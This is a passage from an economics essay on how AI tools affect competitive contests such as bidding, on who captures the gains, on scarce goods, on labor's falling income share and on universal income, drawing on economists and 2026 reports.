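If z is 30%, employment falls 70% as much as forecast when people do all the extra work, 85% as much when agents do half of it, and as much as forecast when agents do it all. Valued output rises 70% as much as forecast in all three cases, as long as AI providers charge only what the computing costs them. If they charge more, the difference is profit that someone receives.

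The people who lose the writing work may find other jobs and produce something valuable there. But the contest also uses chips, electricity and engineers' time that could have produced something else. Data center construction counts as investment and raises GDP while it lasts, whatever the computers later do. Acemoglu notes that extra investment comes out of consumption, and that rising energy use by AI would add to GDP without making anyone better off.

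Share trading is already close to this. No person can take part in a race that a computer wins by 10 millionths of a second, so firms compete by spending on equipment and software.

Agents could also remove one limit on escalation. An official eventually stops reading, after which extra pages don't help a bidder. If the city uses an AI reader too, 9,000 pages take almost none of the official's time, and consultants will keep adding pages as long as this raises their scores. The city could avoid this by having its AI score only a few facts about each bid. That would work like a page limit, unless bidders found something else to improve.

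### The case that saved labor becomes leisure

Tabarrok, the economist who compares 40% unemployment to a three-day week, expects a much better outcome. He told Lichtenberg that Americans' annual working hours have fallen from nearly 3,000 in 1870 to about 1,800 without a matching rise in unemployment. He would welcome seeing work's share of a lifetime fall from 10% to 5% over the next 50 years. That share took about 155 years to fall from 30% to 10%, so halving it in 50 years would require roughly twice the historical rate of proportional decline.

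Tabarrok proposes that governments declare an "AI dividend" and create more public holidays, rather than rely on employers to give workers more time off. This could work even under competition, because rivals who all stop on the same day keep their relative positions.

The record since the Second World War is less encouraging than the long-run average. Leontief (1979) pointed out in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable* that the average work week in American manufacturing fell from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, but was still 41.8 in 1977, even after allowing for longer vacations. Technology and real wages kept improving over those three decades. He feared that if people no longer took the gains as shorter hours, unemployment might follow.

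Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) suggests a simpler reason why hours stopped falling, which is that technology also creates new things people want. Few Americans would accept the health care, housing or computers of 1982 in return for a shorter week. On this view, most of the saved labor went into rebound, leaving little for leisure or escalation.

### American productivity in 2026

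American output per hour has grown 1.8% a year since 2019, according to Anthropic, slightly below the 2.1% average since 1947. If AI were already adding another 1.8 points, growth would be close to 4%. Bove (2026) reports in *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn’t more efficient* that productivity growth instead slowed in the first quarter of 2026.

Escalation would explain such a small effect, but so would slow adoption or a delay like the one with office computers. Bove describes research from the San Francisco Federal Reserve that favors the delay explanation. Output per hour had grown solidly in recent years while total factor productivity had barely risen, and the same gap opened in the mid-1990s, a few years before the full benefits of the internet appeared in the data.

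If firms replaced people with computers in contests, the figures would show the same gap, with output per hour rising but not TFP, because output would stay the same while hours fell and spending on equipment rose. Contests between agents are probably still too small to affect national figures much, but forecasters can't use this pattern alone to distinguish a coming boom from this kind of waste.

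Bove also describes an Atlanta Federal Reserve survey of about 750 executives, who reported larger productivity gains from AI than their companies' revenue implied. Executives would report this if their firms produced more bids and advertisements without winning more business. The Atlanta researchers attribute the difference to a delay in output, and executives may also overestimate what AI does for them.

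There is little sign of extra leisure so far. Danish payroll records, the best evidence on AI users' hours, showed no change through the end of 2024. Tabarrok said in April 2026 that AI had only increased the number of jobs, but by May, according to Bove, US job growth had slowed to a very low rate while the economy kept expanding. Slower hiring means fewer total hours of work, but the free time goes to people without jobs rather than giving workers the three-day week Tabarrok has in mind.

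Researchers would learn more from comparing kinds of work than from national averages. If escalation absorbs much of the time AI saves, hours should fall less in bidding and litigation than in bookkeeping or translation, where AI may save as much time but extra work rarely takes anything from a rival. Once AI agents do most of the competing, hours would fall in both groups, and researchers would have to look at spending on computing instead.

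## Who gains when rivals all have the same AI

What rivals spend on computing is income for whoever sells it, even if the rivals end up where they started. Rivals who get a tool early can also gain. In the ten consultants' contest, each makes an average profit of $1,000 per contract before anyone has AI. The first to get it makes $81,200 while the other nine still pay $100 a page. When a second gets it, the two make $25,000 each. Profits drop to $4,000 each when five have it, and return to $1,000 when all ten do.

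If the city awards a contract every quarter and her rivals take a year to catch up, the first adopter makes about $320,000 extra, which she keeps after they catch up. Only about a tenth of it comes out of her rivals' profits. The rest comes from the ten bidders spending less on proposals while she is so far ahead.

### Splitting a $5,000 saving

Now suppose all ten consultants get the tool at once. The labor for a 90-page bid falls from $9,000 to $4,000, but the seller charges $3,000 for 90 pages, so each consultant saves $2,000. In Tullock's model, she spends all of it on a longer bid. The extra pages also need the tool, so about $860 of the $2,000 goes to the seller and $1,140 to labor.

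The ten consultants together save $50,000 of labor on their original bids but keep none of it. The seller gets $38,600, and the people who write the extra pages get $11,400. The table shows how the split changes with the seller's price, assuming the tool costs $500 to run for every 90 pages.

| Market for the tool | Charge for 90 pages | Pages per bid | All ten pay sellers | All ten pay for labor |
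|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | – | 90 | $0 | $90,000 |
| One seller, charging all it can | $5,000 | 90 | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| A few sellers | $3,000 | 116 | $38,600 | $51,400 |
| Many sellers, charging only their costs | $500 | 180 | $10,000 | $80,000 |

A monopoly seller of the tool can charge up to $5,000, because above that price the consultants would go back to writing without it. At that price it takes the whole saving, and bids stay at their old length. Competition among sellers doesn't benefit the consultants as it normally would, because they spend what they save on longer bids. They still make $1,000 each, and the city has 60 hours of reading instead of 30. If the city buys an AI reader, it pays the AI sellers too.

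A monopoly that charges a flat fee for access to AI can take more than the tool saves. In the earlier two-person contest for $100,000, the rival without AI made about $800 instead of the $25,000 she would make if she had it too, so she would pay up to $24,200 to get it. The seller could charge both of them that much and leave each with $800, which is less than they would have made if nobody had invented the tool.

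Prices on Freelancer.com look more like those of competing sellers. According to Cui and colleagues, the $8.95 monthly plan includes the AI letter writer and 100 bids, or about 9 cents a bid. Workers could instead use GPT-4 for $20 a month. But the platform also sells the right to bid more often. Free members get six bids a month, and a $4.99 plan without the letter writer allows 50. If all 51 bidders on an average job had the $8.95 plan and used all their bids each month, the platform would earn about $4.50 from their bids on that job, though only one of them could get the work.

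Sellers of AI tools pay some of their revenue to the owners of the chips they use. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) shows that owning a fixed stock of computing power isn't enough to earn a lasting profit. If better software lets the same chips do far more than people need, their rental value can fall to almost nothing. It stays high only while computing capacity limits what people can do. That seemed to be the case in June 2026, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel remarked that an Nvidia H100 chip cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though much better chips were available. Contests add to the demand for computing because rivals always have a use for more pages.

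### Reputations, customers and newcomers

Freelancer.com also ranks bids by reputation score by default, and that score depends on a worker's past reviews. Established workers therefore had an advantage even before AI-written letters, and Cui and colleagues suggest that employers' shift towards reputation may add to it. Since total hiring and pay did not change, whatever established workers gained probably came from other applicants.

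Able newcomers lose the most, because they have no work history to rely on in place of a cover letter. Less able newcomers may benefit from looking just like them.

Customers gain when rivals compete by offering something customers want, as banks did with cash machines. They can also gain when AI displaces workers. In Clearer Thinking's *What impact will AI have on jobs and the economy?* (2026), the economist Anton Korinek says that if AI could do everything a radiologist does, many radiologists might become general practitioners, which would lower general practitioners' pay and make appointments cheaper. Patients would gain partly because doctors earned less, and the radiologists' specialist training would be worthless.

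### Goods that machines cannot multiply

If advanced AI makes most goods cheap, people may spend what they save on things that stay scarce, such as lakeside land or a place at the top of a profession. The owners of those things would then capture much of the gain without producing anything more. Song's model shows when this happens:

income from scarce goods = k × (total resources − resources spent on automated goods)

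Here k measures how much people want the scarce goods compared with other things that AI doesn't make. Suppose k is 1, and an economy with resources worth $100 billion uses $40 billion of them for automated goods. Owners of scarce goods receive the other $60 billion. If AI makes automated goods so cheap that people spend only $10 billion on them, the owners receive $90 billion. But if there is a strong rebound, and people respond to low prices by buying so much more that they spend $50 billion, the owners' income falls to $50 billion.

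Equal incomes would not end the rivalry. In Song's model, a person's share of the scarce good is a weighted average of her share of other purchasing power and her share of the scarce asset. When k is 1, the weights are equal. Suppose 100 people have the same purchasing power apart from land, but one of them owns all the land. She uses 50.5% of it, and each of the others uses 0.5%. Dividing the land equally would give each person 1%, but they could still compete for the best spot on the lake, which only one of them could have.

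History gives some reason to doubt that landowners will take most of the gains. Korinek points out that land was one of the two main factors of production before the Industrial Revolution and is now "more like a rounding error". The economist Philip Trammell argues in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) that people invent substitutes for whatever becomes expensive. Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over 50% of American soda sales in 1940 to under 20% today, even though the company could always limit supply to keep the price up. Substitutes are harder to invent for relative status, such as being the richest person in town.

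Trammell also discusses "contest goods", such as legal services, marketing and weapons, whose value depends on how much rivals have. If only a buyer's share of the total matters, doubling everyone's supply halves the value of each unit, so people keep spending the same fraction of their income on these goods. This is Tullock's result applied to a whole economy. The fraction could shrink if extra legal work stopped changing verdicts, or grow if the larger army always won. If it holds steady or grows, the owners of the machines that supply these goods would keep earning from them long after food and clothing had become almost free.

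### Paying for a person

Human attention is scarce too, and workers own it. The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, expects spending to move towards what he calls the relational sector, where customers value having a person provide the service. It includes much of teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality. Imas cites research attributing over 75% of past shifts between sectors to rising incomes, which change what people want, rather than to changes in relative prices. Starbucks, which could automate much of its work, is hiring more baristas per store after deciding that cutting staff had been a mistake.

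In experiments by Imas and Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay about twice as much for a product when they learned that some others, chosen at random, couldn't get it. In later work with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid for art prints, being the only copy added 44% to the value of a print made by a person but only 21% to one made by AI.

These results are evidence of demand for human work, but they also suggest that some of this demand is positional. If buyers pay extra because others go without, the artist earns more and the buyers as a group gain less than they pay for. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that visible human involvement will become a luxury status symbol. Evidence for this is still thin, and *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) notes that nobody has systematically documented people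 wanting human-made goods more because they cost more. Demand for human work also need not be positional, since a patient who wants a human nurse presumably wants one whether or not other patients have one.

Trammell doubts that such preferences can keep labor's share of income high. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses and yurts, and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, and singers still earn a tiny share of income. AI could speed up this kind of invention. Time is also limited, so a concert might lose its audience to better machine-made entertainment even if tickets were free.

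Imas replies that performers are the wrong example, because education, care, hospitality and similar services already employ nearly 50 million Americans. He accepts that labor's overall share may fall and claims only that it will stay substantial. That seems plausible as long as people prefer human teachers and nurses, but Trammell's argument about new goods is stronger over the very long run. Imas told Patel that economists lack the data they need, such as how much more patients would pay for a doctor to deliver a diagnosis that AI made.

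### Labor's share of income

Korinek thinks labor's share of income is almost certain to fall but doesn't know whether wages will. If the share halved from 60% to 30% while output per person rose tenfold, average pay would be five times as high. If output per person rose by only half, average pay would fall by a quarter.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Trammell and Patel argue that under full automation nearly all income would go to the owners of capital. Small savers may miss much of it, because large investors can buy into private AI companies that ordinary retirement accounts can't. Trammell adds that rich people who compete over who owns the most will save more than those who compete by buying mansions, so they will come to hold most of the wealth. Their savings would pay for more machines, and their rivalry would need no human labor.

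Even in theory, automating every task is not enough by itself for capital to take all income. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, derive the condition under which it does. Trammell and Patel claim that a global progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, separates that claim from their forecast for labor. Even if labor's share of income went to zero, a government could instead tax consumption and use the money to buy shares for everyone.

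American workers' share of income is already very low. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, while profits reached a record share. According to the article, 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since 1929, when records began. The share in 1929 was 49.5%, according to FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income*. Another official measure, workers' compensation as a share of output, fell to a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026.

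AI can't explain most of this decline. The Federal Reserve's Barr said the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began falling in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) cites workers' weaker bargaining position since the pandemic. Imas mentions research finding that the share has not fallen when the accounting is consistent.

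A lower share of income for workers doesn't have to mean lower pay. The think tank ITIF calculates that wages and salaries rose 68% between early 2015 and early 2026, before adjusting for inflation, while rental income rose 92%. Rental income includes the rent homeowners would receive if they let their own homes, and ITIF blames its rise on a housing shortage. Some of the income that workers seem to have lost to capital therefore went to people who owned scarce housing, many of them workers themselves. However, real hourly pay fell by 0.1% in the year to mid-2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026).

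The labor share also can't show whether AI's output is worth having. With a few sellers in the market, labor's share of the ten consultants' spending falls from 100% to 57%, and the only result is longer bids. It would fall just as far if the tool helped them produce something people wanted.

### What a universal income would buy

A universal income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. People could use it to work less or to try to outbid each other. Suppose a town has 100 homes and 100 households, and each household starts to receive $12,000 a year from outside the town. If each household bids a third of that for a better home and nobody builds new homes, the families probably stay where they are, but rents rise by $4,000 a year and landlords collect an extra $400,000. Each household still has $8,000 a year left, enough to replace the pay from eight 40-hour weeks at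 $25 an hour.

If the money comes from taxes within the town, its residents have no more to spend in total. Song shows that the effect on the price of scarce goods then depends on how much of an extra dollar each person spends on them. If taxpayers would have spent 20 cents of each dollar on housing, rents rise when the poorer recipients spend 30 cents and fall when they spend only 10 because they need food and clothes first.

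Under a universal income, the taxes may increase leisure more than the payments do. Ana and Ben both work 60 hours because the extra hours add $50,000 to what each can expect from the partnership, and they value the free time they give up at only $30,000. If a 45% tax cut the partnership's value to $55,000, the extra hours would gain each of them only $27,500, so both would work 40 hours. A universal income without the tax would have this effect only if it made them value that free time at more than $50,000. Neither the tax nor the payments would change much if Ana and Ben mainly wanted the title of partner.

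A trial that pays a few hundred people could show whether they work less, but it would show little about rents, because too few people would have extra money to bid them up. Researchers would need to pay everyone in some towns and compare rents there with rents in similar towns.

A universal income could also affect what the economy produces. Korinek expects firms to make whatever people with money want, so without some redistribution they might increasingly serve the very rich. Imas worries that people who can't earn wages would depend on a payment that the next government could stop. He sees an advantage in giving everyone shares in companies, because people would own them, though nobody knows which companies will do well.

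How a government raises the money matters as much as how it pays it out. Trammell and Patel discussed taxing land or consumption. If the higher rents in the town came entirely from competition for good locations, a land tax could take back the landlords' $400,000 without reducing the amount of land. That would pay for a third of the town's universal income.
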